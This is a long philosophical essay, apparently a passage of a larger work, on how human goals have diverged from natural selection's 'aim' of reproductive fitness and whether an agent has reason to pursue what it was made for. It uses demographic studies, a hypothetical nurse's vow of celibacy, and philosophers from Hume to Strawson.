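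In rich countries today, nearly all children survive however many siblings they have, so extra care for each child would have to increase the number of grandchildren or great-grandchildren to improve a parent's reproductive fitness. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that it does, according to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. In an economy that rewards education, a few well-schooled children may prosper, and their prosperity may eventually lead to more descendants than a large family would have.

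If a couple have two children instead of four so that they can invest more in each, each child must have twice as many children as they otherwise would for the couple to have the same number of grandchildren. If the children also stop at two so that they can invest in theirs, the family falls further behind. As Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, the investment has to produce extra children at some point, or it will raise only the family's social position.

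The best evidence comes from about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females* (2009) tested whether those with a moderate number of children had the most grandchildren, as one would expect if large families harmed the next generation's prospects. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed the same group's descendants for up to four generations and compared their school marks, education, income and number of children.

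The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that descendants of small families did better at school and earned more, especially if the family was already well off. But they did not have enough extra children to make up for their smaller numbers, so having few children reduced the total number of long-term descendants.

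The study can't show what would have happened if the same parents had had more children. Perhaps the parents of large families were healthier or fonder of children, and their descendants took after them, which would hide some of the disadvantages of a large family. The youngest generation also hadn't finished having children. Even so, the disadvantages would have to be very large to reverse the result.

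Low fertility might still leave people with more descendants in the long run. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists several theories of how it could, including one by James Boone and Karen Kessler. They suggested in 1999 that high status might matter most in rare disasters, when prominent families are more likely to survive. Data from four fairly calm generations in Sweden can't rule this out, but the survival advantage would have to be large. Compared with a line that averages two children, one that averages three grows by an extra factor of 1.5 each generation, so after four generations it is about five times as large. To catch up, members of the smaller line would need to be five times as likely to survive a disaster that struck about once a century.

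### Wealth without more children

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining reviewed evidence from modern populations and found that people with more wealth and success tended to have fewer children. This was a problem for sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Sociobiologists assumed that individuals use favourable circumstances to increase their genes' share of the next generation, which implies that the wealthiest and most successful people should have the most children.

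*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites studies of many small-scale societies where, as expected, people with more food or property had more children, particularly if they were men. But other studies found no association or a negative one, especially in populations that had become part of a market economy.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations. One, from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that labour markets reward skills, and there is no obvious limit to how much parents can spend on a child's education. A herder with twice as many cattle could feed more children, but a lawyer whose salary doubles can spend the extra money on better schools for the same two children. This would make Vining's problem a case of failed proxies, in which parents still want their children to do well and still care about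 status, but pursuing these things no longer leads to a larger family.

Later research gives more mixed results, mainly for men. Liu and Lummaa (2013) report that among Swedish men aged 45 to 55 in 2000, those of low status were at high risk of having no marriage partner, and that low-status men in countries such as Brazil, South Africa and the United States were also more likely never to have married. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* reports that across 23 nations, people in crowded places had fewer children, but a high income weakened this association, more so for men. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than their poorer compatriots in future.

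Vining's correlation may therefore be disappearing, but this wouldn't fully solve the problem. A well-paid man with two children has left more descendants than a poor man who never found a partner. But he could probably support six, so he still isn't using his wealth to have more children as sociobiologists assumed he would.

### Did contraception break anything?

A common account is that selection gave people a desire for sex, which used to produce babies until contraception broke the link. Some critics deny that contraception broke the link. They argue that wanting sex was never enough to leave descendants, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. Selection must also have favoured desires to have children and to care for them, which most people still have.

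The critics add that limiting births is not new. People have used condom-like devices for thousands of years, and foragers have often killed or abandoned newborns they could not support. The anthropologists Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide, often because the mother was not yet in a stable relationship. Foragers also tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. So perhaps people have always weighed children against other things, and still do in new circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers.

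French couples began to have smaller families in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill existed, so modern contraception can't fully explain falling birth rates.

However, limiting births could raise a forager's fitness. A woman who has to carry her youngest child while she gathers food may lose both children if another arrives too soon. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in the 1980s that !Kung women in the Kalahari would raise the most children if they gave birth about every four years, which is roughly what they did (though later researchers questioned the data). A couple in Milan who stop at one child are not saving that child's life by doing so. The same desires may be at work in both cases, but acting on them, which once helped children survive, now leaves people with fewer descendants.

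The critics are therefore right that contraception didn't give people new aims, but their argument doesn't show that people's conduct still serves fitness. One reader of Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replied that people plainly fail to spread their genes as well as they could, often know this, and often choose it anyway. Such conduct departs from reproductive fitness, even if the desires behind it are old.

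The size of the departure depends on what people are compared with. A commenter on the essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* judged that people produce babies at a rate much better than chance but much worse than the optimum. Both judgments seem right. Creatures with randomly chosen desires would presumably leave no descendants, and people average about two children, whereas the Hutterites averaged ten.

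### What people would turn down

Another way to test people's aims is to consider what they would give up for more descendants. Imagine an operation that removes someone's enjoyment of scenery and art and replaces it with a mechanism that better serves the same reproductive functions, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. The surgeon also makes up for any loss of attractiveness to potential partners. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once, but most people would surely refuse.

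A starker offer is to die now and have one's atoms rearranged into a machine that spreads one's genes as efficiently as possible. Accepting would greatly increase one's fitness, but almost everyone would find the offer horrifying.

These cases are far-fetched, and people may distrust anyone who offers to alter their minds. But there are everyday cases too, such as a couple who would rather have a quiet house than a third child. People can care a great deal about their children and still give up some fitness for other things they value, though this argument is only about their aims.

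### Eight billion people

Cannell instead argues from outcomes that humans are an evolutionary success. There were 8.2 billion people in 2024 (United Nations, 2024), compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell puts human success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by intelligent dinosaurs, but we don't.

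The missing ruins are weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows only humans have built cities, and human birth rates have been falling for little more than two centuries. Population growth doesn't show that people want or try to have many children. According to UNFPA, the world's population has more than tripled since 1950, while the fertility rate has fallen by more than half. The population grew mainly because fewer people died young.

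*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people's interests in things other than reproduction may have increased their numbers. Those interests led to industrial civilisation, which allowed the population to explode, so a species more devoted to reproduction might have ended up with a smaller population. This is possible, though it's hard to see how anyone could test it. If it's true, people did very well reproductively while aiming at other things, at least in absolute numbers.

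However, as the example of genes A and B showed, selection favours variants that reproduce more than others in the same population, so the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is not relevant. Someone who has one child while others average two contributes a smaller than average share of the next generation, whether the population is eight billion or eight thousand.

The world's population may not stay high either. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Aris reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. If fertility then settled at 1.5 children per woman and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be 71% as large as the one before. Nine billion people would become about 300 million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years, unless groups with larger families came to make up most of the population.

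Humanity's record can also be defended on a broader measure than the number of births. On this view, natural selection favours whatever lasts, whether genes, ideas or rocks at the bottom of a mountain. People want to survive and want humanity to continue, and our descendants might one day spread through the galaxy. If they do, the desires that selection produced will have served its supposed goal very well, despite surroundings very different from those in which they evolved.

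This changes the criterion from fitness to survival. A tortoise that lives for two hundred years without breeding has a fitness of zero. The long survival of a species is not what selection favours either, as the example of gene A showed. People's wish to survive is also weak evidence that they share selection's criterion, because staying alive is useful for almost any aim.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want their genes to spread, if "genes" means heritable traits rather than pieces of DNA, because they want a future with many people who resemble them. But nearly everyone has most of the traits that people hope will continue, such as language and love of children. A stranger's children will carry on those traits just as well, so someone who wants humanity to flourish can be content to have no children.

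## Can an evolved agent choose its own goals?

Clara, a hypothetical 26-year-old nurse, has always wanted children. One summer she works at a clinic that a religious order runs in a poor district, and she spends the next two years deciding whether to join the order. The sisters take a vow of celibacy because they think a nurse with a family would have less time for patients. Clara's parents hope for grandchildren and try to talk her out of joining. She still wants children, but she takes the vow.

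A woman who has vowed not to have children isn't aiming at reproduction, and her conduct almost certainly lowers her fitness. If she would otherwise have had two children, Hamilton's rule implies that her vow would have to enable her siblings to raise more than four extra children to make up for the loss, but she spends her days helping strangers. It is less clear whether she chose her goal. A jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle also departs from what selection favours, and nobody thinks it chose to. A chosen goal is one that an agent endorses or adopts after reflecting on its desires, and a sceptic may doubt that an evolved agent can have one.

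### The cause of a goal and its content, again

The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection made the faculties with which Clara reflects and decides.
2. Whatever those faculties produce serves or expresses what selection made them for.
3. So Clara's vow serves or expresses what selection made her faculties for, and is not a goal of her own.

Few biologists would reject the first premise, although upbringing also shapes how people reason. The second premise also has some support. In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) describe general-purpose learning and reasoning as tools for achieving evolutionary goals, such as getting resources, in unfamiliar surroundings. The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested that "genetic algorithms" underlie moral and religious reflection.

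The phrase "serves or expresses" makes the second premise ambiguous. If the premise means only that selection is among the causes of whatever Clara decides, it is true, but then the conclusion is also only about causes, and her goal can still be her own. If it means that whatever she decides aims at reproduction or promotes it, the conclusion would follow, but the premise is false, as the vow shows. The argument seems to work because the premise is plausible in the first sense and the conclusion is interesting in the second.

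Natural selection can explain why we are able to reason without explaining the conclusions we reach. It produced the brain that can work out that 391 is 17 times 23, but nobody would explain that answer by how many children our ancestors had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that Wilson assumed his own biological research was autonomous, meaning that evolved instincts don't explain it away, but denied that moral reflection was. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit a line of thought, it would discredit his biology as well.

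Clara's goal can differ from what selection favours whether or not there are facts about which goals to have. A sceptic may be right that there are no such facts, even though there are facts about arithmetic.

Perhaps Clara's real motive is admiration, which often helped our ancestors find partners and allies. We could test this by asking whether she would keep the vow if nobody ever learned of it. Even if she wouldn't, a desire for admiration is only a proxy for fitness, and she keeps the vow knowing that it will leave her childless.

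The argument also treats selection as if it gave Clara orders. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice in order to achieve a goal. Biologists can usefully model genes or selection this way, but neither compares options. So selection can't literally have chosen the vow, though it can be part of the chooser's history.

### Rebelling against the genes

In *Memes*, the last chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) claimed that humans alone can rebel against "the tyranny of the selfish replicators". A replicator is anything that gets copied, such as a gene. Dawkins argued that people can rebel because they have foresight, which replicators lack. In the hawk–dove game, hawks spread even though individuals would have more offspring on average if all were doves. People can foresee this, agree to behave like doves, and discuss how to stop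 anyone from cheating.

Lewontin, together with the biologist Steven Rose and the psychologist Leon Kamin, accused Dawkins and Wilson of inconsistency, saying that they explained behaviour by genes and then invoked a free will independent of biology. Dawkins replied that genes influence behaviour statistically and that other influences can modify or override theirs. He gave the example of sexual desire, which he presumed his critics would agree had evolved and could easily restrain when necessary.

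This is a good answer to the objection that rebellion requires a soul, since the brain does the restraining. But "rebel" is misleading, because genes don't give orders for Clara to disobey. Foresight let her compare a life at the clinic with a life as a mother. It doesn't explain why the patients mattered more to her, since a man who wants as many descendants as possible also plans ahead, and so do people who agree to act like doves for their own long-term benefit.

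### The leash

In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. He thought the leash was very long, but that the effects of values on the gene pool would inevitably limit which ones people hold.

Some vows of celibacy fit this view. In 2022 the anthropologist Alberto Micheletti and colleagues reported on a Buddhist population in western China where parents sometimes sent a son to a monastery. Men whose brother was a monk had more children than other men, and people whose son was a monk had more grandchildren.

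The researchers' model suggests that it matters who decides whether a son becomes a monk. Suppose that a monk gives up three children and his brothers have four more between them because they don't have to share the family's property with him. His parents gain a grandchild. But under Hamilton's rule, a brother's child counts half as much to the monk as his own, so the four extra children count as two, fewer than the three he gave up. Selection could therefore favour parents who send a son to the monastery, but not sons who volunteer. To the extent that the parents decided, the vow doesn't show that the monk chose his own goals.

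This explanation doesn't fit Clara, because her parents opposed her vow and her siblings gain little from it. Wilson could reply that a few people like Clara don't contradict his claim, which is about the values that last in a population. He would be right, but a limit on which values last doesn't determine what each person's values are about. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, who study how genes and culture evolve together, accept that genes hold culture on a leash. But they compare culture to a large, clever and independent dog, and say it's hard to tell which of the two is leading the other.

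The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the leash to describe how tightly genes fix an individual's behaviour. In his book *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), organisms are "vehicles" for their genes, but human vehicles can define goals of their own. In a review of the book, the psychologist Susan Blackmore compares a bacterium with a Mars rover. The bacterium is on a short leash, since its genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances. The rover is on a long leash because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth can't steer it around every rock. They have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them.

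Similarly, genes can't specify what a long-lived animal should do in every situation. They still control some human responses closely, such as thirst and sexual arousal, but other responses depend on general goals and on reasoning about how to achieve them. Prospect's *What drives the human* reports that Stanovich distinguishes two standards for judging behaviour: evolutionary rationality, which is acting in ways that help the genes replicate, and instrumental rationality, which is acting in ways that fulfil the organism's goals. The two often coincide, because an organism has to stay alive to keep reproducing, but they can diverge when its surroundings change.

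In the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich describes decoupling, the mental ability that he thinks lets people revise their goals. Automatic processes run whenever something triggers them, but slower reasoning can copy a thought and keep the copy separate from beliefs about the real world. For example, a child can pretend that a banana is a telephone without coming to believe that bananas are telephones. Similarly, an adult can imagine having a goal they don't yet have and use it to criticise their present one.

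When Clara holds a friend's baby, she automatically longs for one of her own. Decoupling lets her imagine feeling this longing at 45 without regretting the vow. On Stanovich's account, she chose by reasoning, and she could do so because her genes don't fix her goals in detail.

However, an agent can act in unexpected ways and still pursue the goal it was given, as a rover does when it takes an unexpected route round a crater. Clara may likewise have inherited a general goal, such as "be useful to your group", and found an unusual way to achieve it through reasoning. This is a reasonable guess about where her concern for strangers came from, but people can also apply general reasoning to goals other than those it evolved to serve. Someone who can ask whether a route leads to food can also ask whether food is worth the trouble. Chiappe and MacDonald's view that reasoning is a tool for evolutionary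 goals therefore supports an account of why reasoning evolved, but leaves open what people now use it for.

Cosmides and Tooby (2021) argue in *Adaptationism* that, from an evolutionary perspective, modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge are the wrong ones for measuring human rationality. They have a point if the question is how well evolved reasoning does what it evolved to do. But a scientist who wants knowledge, or a nurse who wants a well-run clinic, can still reason well or badly about how to get it.

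We also can't tell whether a goal belongs to the genes or to the person just by checking whether it comes from an automatic response or from reasoning. Stanovich himself discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck acts on a gut feeling of sympathy, and feels guilty because of what he has learned about right and wrong. Most readers are glad that his sympathy wins. Reasoning can therefore serve bad goals that a person picked up without examining them, so Clara's goal isn't her own just because she reasoned about it.

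### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, asked what it takes for a desire to be a person's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug, to know what it's like, but doesn't want to act on the craving.

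Usually, however, people who want to have a desire also want it to govern what they do. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he calls a creature without any such volitions a "wanton". He counts babies as wantons, and assumes without argument that all nonhuman animals are too. A wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

Two addicts illustrate the difference. Both want the drug and also want to stop, and both always end up taking it. One hates his addiction and fights it as hard as he can. He has sided with his desire to stop, so taking the drug is a defeat for him. The other, a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one prevails, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him.

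Clara wants children and wants to look after her patients, and she wants the second desire to be the one she acts on. She doesn't have to get rid of the first. Suppose another nurse at the clinic has the same two desires, never thinks about which should prevail, and is so busy that she never has children. The two women may leave equally few descendants, but only Clara has chosen her goal. On Frankfurt's account, she chose it by siding with one of her desires against the other.

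A person can therefore choose a goal and fail to live by it. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free if they are free to have the will they want. If Clara kept breaking her vow and hated doing so, she would have chosen her goal without being free to act on it.

But why should a second-order desire count for more than a first-order one? We could ask Clara whether she wants to want to put her patients first, and so on without end. Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011) suggests that three levels above the original desire is a realistic limit for most people. It describes a smoker called John who would prefer not to want to smoke. If he still prefers that after thinking about it, he may join a programme to help him stop. Or he may find that he cares more about smoking than about being someone who doesn't want to, and his wish to change may gradually fade.

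Frankfurt answers that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with a desire, because they have then decided that no further questions remain. This describes well how people stop deliberating, but it's less convincing about when they should stop, because someone who joined a cult at fifteen may have no doubts either. Frankfurt admits that people can form second-order volitions carelessly. We therefore also need to know how Clara reached her commitment, and whether she could still reconsider it.

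### Freedom that comes in degrees

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered the sceptic by arguing that freedom is a set of abilities that grew over evolutionary time and requires no break in the chain of physical causes. A bacterium can swim away from a poison once it meets it, and a bird can dodge an approaching branch. People can also foresee dangers years ahead, and because they have language, they can ask one another for reasons and discuss the answers.

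Maxwell (2010), in *Darwinian Theory Reinterpreted*, similarly holds that blind evolution eventually produced beings who can decide for themselves what they want, at least some of the time and to some extent. Clara, for example, was better able to choose at 26 than at six, and would have been less able to if she had been exhausted or if the sisters had lied to her about the order.

Dennett also warned against looking for a tiny inner self that does the choosing. The smaller we imagine the self to be, the more we have to treat as outside it, until even Clara's own memories and sympathies seem to be external forces controlling her. On Dennett's view, Clara as a whole person made the decision, over two years that included a summer of nursing, arguments with her parents and several changes of mind.

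This account of the abilities is persuasive, but a person could have all of them and use them only to serve goals that other people instilled through culture.

### Does culture do the choosing?

Clara probably wouldn't have thought of taking a vow of celibacy if no one had taken one before. Dawkins proposed that ideas, tunes and customs, which he called memes, are replicators, like genes. Memes spread when people imitate one another, and they can spread without helping anyone's genes. His example was celibacy among priests, which may spread better than marriage if marriage takes up time that a priest could spend influencing young people.

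Suppose, for instance, that a celibate priest inspires an average of 1.2 pupils to become celibate priests, while a married one inspires 0.8 to become married priests. If both kinds are equally common at first, then after ten rounds of recruitment 98% of priests are celibate, although none of the celibate ones has had a child. (The recruits all have parents, so the custom depends on most people not adopting it.)

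Dawkins admitted that memes change a good deal as people pass them on, and later wrote that he wasn't sure whether culture evolves by a Darwinian process. Boyd and Richerson reached a similar result without assuming that ideas copy themselves accurately. In their models, people learn from teachers and leaders as well as from their parents. If becoming a teacher takes years that someone might have spent raising children, values that help people become teachers can spread even though they reduce fertility. Learning from others usually raises fitness because it saves a lot of trial and error, so selection can favour it even if people sometimes pick up customs that leave them childless.

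Either way, culture is a source of goals that selection on genes didn't supply. That helps to explain how Clara could depart from fitness, but it also lets the sceptic argue that culture, rather than her genes, may now control her. Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion*, another review of Stanovich's book, notes that our own goals aren't necessarily good for us, since memes can give us goals too.

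Blackmore thinks humans are vehicles for genes and memes, with no inner self apart from these, so "there is no one to rebel". She also asks why a person who accepts this should put the vehicle's interests first, as Stanovich does. Someone might instead care most about the earth's ecosystems, or about preserving great works of science and literature.

Blackmore's question reveals a weakness in Stanovich's account if the vehicle's interests are its own survival and happiness. Clara took her vow for her patients' sake and may be less happy as a result. But people who put ecosystems or literature first also have goals of their own, so Blackmore's examples show how widely chosen goals can vary. The absence of an inner self also does not show that nobody chooses. Clara, a person with a brain, a body and a history, compared two ways of life.

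Claiming that culture chose Clara's goal repeats the sceptic's earlier mistake of confusing a goal's cause with its content. The order's teaching helped cause her goal, but the goal is to treat the sick, not to spread that teaching. Memes, like genes, don't compare options, but the order's recruiters do, and they could have effectively made the choice for her. If a boy enters a religious school at eleven, never hears anyone question celibacy and takes the vow at sixteen, his teachers did much of the choosing.

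Stanovich therefore separates memes that people absorb without thinking from memes that they examine first. Clara asked married nurses how they managed, and talked to a woman who had left the order. She might well have decided against the vow if she had learned that married nurses treated just as many patients, whereas the boy wouldn't have known to ask. Most real people are somewhere between Clara and the boy, and they can't always tell where. The standards Clara used to judge the order also came partly from her upbringing, and Stanovich agrees that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge memes.

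### Nobody chooses the values they start with

The philosopher Galen Strawson turned this problem into a general argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). Clara took the vow because of what she valued. To be ultimately responsible for taking it, she would have to be responsible for her values, so she would have to have chosen them. But she could choose them only on the basis of earlier principles, which Strawson calls P1. She would also have to have chosen P1, on the basis of still earlier principles, P2, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

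Chance would not make Clara responsible for her choice. If a random event in her brain had determined her choice, she would be no more responsible for that event than for her genes.

Strawson means responsibility in a sense so strong that it would at least make sense to think eternal punishment or reward could be just. He allows that people can change themselves in some respects, but argues that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depends on how they already are. The argument therefore doesn't show that Clara's goals are the ones selection or her parents gave her. It applies equally to her brother, who decides after much thought to have four children, because he didn't choose his first values either.

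Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, asks whether we would gain anything if we could choose all our values from nothing. A self without any preferences would have no reason to pick one value over another, and it couldn't tell good values from bad ones. If it came to care about the sick, that would be an accident rather than a considered choice. So we need some values we didn't choose in order to choose well.

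Klemick adds that people's values and actions influence each other. Clara went to the clinic partly because she cared about poor patients, but working there made her care much more. She hadn't known it would. As Klemick concedes, Clara's reasons for going had causes of their own, so this doesn't end the regress.

Stanovich uses an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath to describe how people can revise some of their values while relying on others, without a starting point outside all of them. Sailors with rotten planks in their boat would like to repair it on dry land, but if they can't reach land, they can stand on some planks while they replace others.

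Clara might start with sympathy for the sick and a strong wish to please her mother. Sympathy leads her to question how much her mother's approval should count. Later, her respect for honesty makes her ask whether she helps patients for their sake or because she likes being needed, and she changes how she works. After thirty years, she may have revised every value she started with, though each time she relied on other values that she wasn't questioning at the time.

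This method isn't guaranteed to work because, as Stanovich says, the plank someone stands on may be rotten too. The boy from the religious school might judge each of his doubts by his teachers' standards and become more certain every year. Meeting people with different values makes such errors easier to notice but can't rule them out.

People can revise their goals from within, so they aren't stuck with the ones they start with. But this doesn't refute Strawson's claim about ultimate responsibility, because Clara's starting values and the people she happened to meet influenced every later step. Nobody seems to have a good reply to that. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Strawson says he is certain of his conclusion but can't really live with it from day to day.

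### What sentience adds

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings such as pleasure and pain. A thing can pursue a goal without it. Maxwell's simplest example is a thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature. Its goal explains what it does, but unlike people and many animals, it doesn't mind if the room gets cold, as far as anyone can tell. Maxwell thinks we understand people and animals partly by imagining how things feel to them, which would be pointless with a thermostat.

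Pleasure and suffering may give an agent goals that matter to it. Natural selection explains why a thorn in a dog's paw hurts, but the dog wants the pain to stop. The pain is bad for the dog whether or not it affects how many puppies the dog has.

Some philosophers think that nothing can matter to a creature that feels nothing, while others think that having aims is enough for things to matter to it. Clara has both feelings and aims, so her vow doesn't settle which view is right.

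But feeling pain doesn't enable the dog to revise its goals. To do that, it would have to consider its own desire and ask whether to act on it. A newborn baby can suffer long before it can do this. It also seems possible for something to revise its goals without feeling anything. An engineer could design a thermostat that checked its target temperature against a fuel budget and replaced the target if it would use too much fuel. The thermostat would be crudely revising one goal by means of another, but there would still be no reason to think it felt anything.

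In people, the two capacities work together. Because Clara knows what pain is like, she can understand what is at stake for a patient who can't afford treatment and weigh that against her own wishes. But her feelings didn't decide the matter by themselves. Her longing for a child was also a feeling, possibly her strongest, and she had to decide how much it should count.

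## Does an agent have reason to pursue what it was made for?

Even if Clara was able to choose her own goal, she may have chosen badly. Suppose her father tells her that evolution made her to be a mother. He is right that selection favoured women who wanted children, and this helps explain why she wants them. But he also thinks this history gives her a reason to have them, meaning something that counts in favour of doing so, and biology alone can't establish that.

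### From "is" to "ought"

The best-known attempt to base ethics on evolution is *The Data of Ethics* (1879) by the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer regarded conduct as more evolved the better it fits acts to ends. Simple animals do little to keep themselves alive, more evolved ones also raise their young well, and the most evolved people pursue their ends without obstructing anyone else's. This is roughly the conduct that people call good, and Spencer concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. (He wasn't urging anyone to have as many children as possible. Evolved conduct, for him, produced long and full lives, which is a different measure from relative fitness.)

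David Hume had identified the difficulty with such arguments in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), more than a century before Darwin published. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. Clara's father makes the same switch:

1. Selection favoured women who wanted children.
2. So Clara ought to have children.

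The conclusion follows only if he adds a premise, such as that people ought to do what selection favoured. Biology doesn't supply that premise, and it would be hard to defend on other grounds. On that premise, the Dutchman who fathered at least 550 children by donating sperm would be a model for other men. Selection can even favour a gene that spreads until its species dies out, and hardly anyone would think the gene's carriers had a reason to help it spread.

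Facts about evolution can still bear on what Clara should do when combined with something she cares about. If people feel disgust at rotten meat because such meat made their ancestors ill, the disgust is a useful warning to anyone who wants to stay healthy. Her father could argue that the wish for children is so strong that she will be unhappy without them. That is a serious argument, but it is about her happiness and would be just as good if the wish had some other origin.

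The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is not identical to any property that science studies. He called denying this the naturalistic fallacy and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, found it both in hedonists such as Bentham and in evolutionary ethics. One of his arguments was that we can always sensibly ask whether something with a given natural property, such as high fitness, is good. This shows at most that "good" and "fit" differ in meaning, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it is. But anyone who thinks that goodness and fitness are identical still needs an argument, and has to show why the sperm donor and the lethal gene are not counterexamples.

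Moore's specific criticisms of Spencer, in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, are more damaging. "Survival of the fittest" means only that those fittest to survive do so. If the earth gradually cooled, a species we consider far inferior might outlast us. Moore also points out that Spencer elsewhere relies on a different claim, that more evolved conduct is better provided that life is pleasant on the whole. Pleasure is then the test, and evolution is at best a guide to it. It may be a poor guide, because a small amount of very enjoyable life can contain more pleasure than a large amount that is barely worth living. For example, a hundred people with 20 units of pleasure each have twice as much in total as a thousand people with one unit each. Moore doesn't object to the claim that evolution has been progress on the whole, but we would have to know what is good before we could check it.

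The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argued in an 1893 lecture that moral progress depends on fighting the natural process. He agreed that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral ones had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He thought the struggle for existence rewards self-assertion, while ethics requires self-restraint and helping as many people as possible become fit to survive.

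The philosopher John Dewey replied in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) that the people who resist this process are part of nature too, and that in a society, being fit includes getting on with others. Hamilton's rule also shows that selection can favour helping. Huxley was right that ethics must often oppose what selection favours, but making opposition a rule would be a mistake. Clara's brother, who is bringing up four children lovingly, has no reason to stop just because selection favours what he is doing.

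### If somebody had made her on purpose

Natural selection has no intentions, so there is none for Clara to honour. Perhaps it would be different if a person had designed her. In *Existentialism is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) gives the example of a paper-knife, whose maker starts with an idea of what it is and what it is for. People often think God made humans in the same way. Sartre argues that if there is no God, nobody had an idea of human beings before they existed, so they exist first and define themselves afterwards by what they do.

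Even if people did have a maker, it would take a separate argument to show that they ought to do what the maker wanted. Imagine a woman called Dora, who has the same genes as Clara and a similar upbringing. But a rich man called Victor, who wanted to found a dynasty, paid geneticists to put Dora's genome together and then raised her as his daughter. At 26, Dora wants to join the order too.

Dora will be a failure by Victor's standard, much as a blunt paper-knife is, but she can ask why she should care about his standard. If a maker's intention were enough to create a reason, someone who made a child to commit a murder would give the child a reason to commit it. The maker's plan doesn't seem to count in favour of the murder at all. A defender could say that it does but that other reasons outweigh it, which seems less plausible.

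Victor's wish may still count for something, because other people's wishes often do. But Clara's parents, who didn't design her, also want grandchildren. To have a stronger claim than they do, Victor would need something more, such as a promise, a debt of gratitude or ownership.

Promises bind the people who make them, and Dora made none before she existed. If she had taken Victor's money for nursing school at 20 and promised him grandchildren in return, she would have some reason to keep her word, though whether anyone should hold her to it is a separate question. But that reason would come from her promise, and she would have it even if someone else had designed her. Clara's promise to the sisters gives her a reason not to have children, and she can't have made a competing promise to natural selection.

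Gratitude applies more widely, because people can owe it without having agreed to anything. Hume thought ingratitude to parents the most horrid of crimes. But he noted that nobody blames a sapling that overtops and kills the oak whose seed it grew from, even though it destroys what caused it to exist, as a child who murders a parent does. Hume concluded that we don't discover wrongness by reasoning about such relations. Here we need only the narrower conclusion that causing something to exist doesn't by itself put it in one's debt.

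Hume considered the objection that a sapling has no will, and answered that a will only gives the same relation a different cause. That seems wrong about gratitude, which depends heavily on why someone acted. Dora owes Victor more for sitting up with her when she was ill than for creating her to serve his dynasty. Even a large debt of gratitude calls for thanks, and perhaps help in old age, but not for living as the benefactor wishes. A man whose loving parents hoped he would be a doctor doesn't wrong them by becoming a carpenter. Selection gave Clara good eyesight without any intention of helping her, so she can be glad of it, as she might be glad of good weather, without owing gratitude for it.

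Ownership is the least promising ground for saying that an agent has reason to pursue what it was made for. An artisan who makes a paper-knife from his own steel may decide what to do with it, and the philosopher John Locke argued similarly that people are God's property because God made them. But almost everyone now agrees that one human being can't own another, so paying for Dora's genome doesn't make her Victor's property. Natural selection can't own anything, so it doesn't own the agents it produces either.

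A religious reader may object that God is nothing like Victor. If a maker is perfectly good and knows everything, then what the maker intends for people is presumably good for them, and they have excellent reason to pursue it. But that reason depends on the maker's goodness and knowledge, so an equally good and wise being who hadn't made them would deserve the same trust.

### What is good for a kind of creature

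Clara's father might have a better argument that doesn't depend on a maker. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson held that what is good for a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is, a view called Aristotelian naturalism. When Lewis interviewed Foot for Philosophy Now (*Philippa Foot*), she accepted Thompson's summary of her position, that vice is a form of natural defect.

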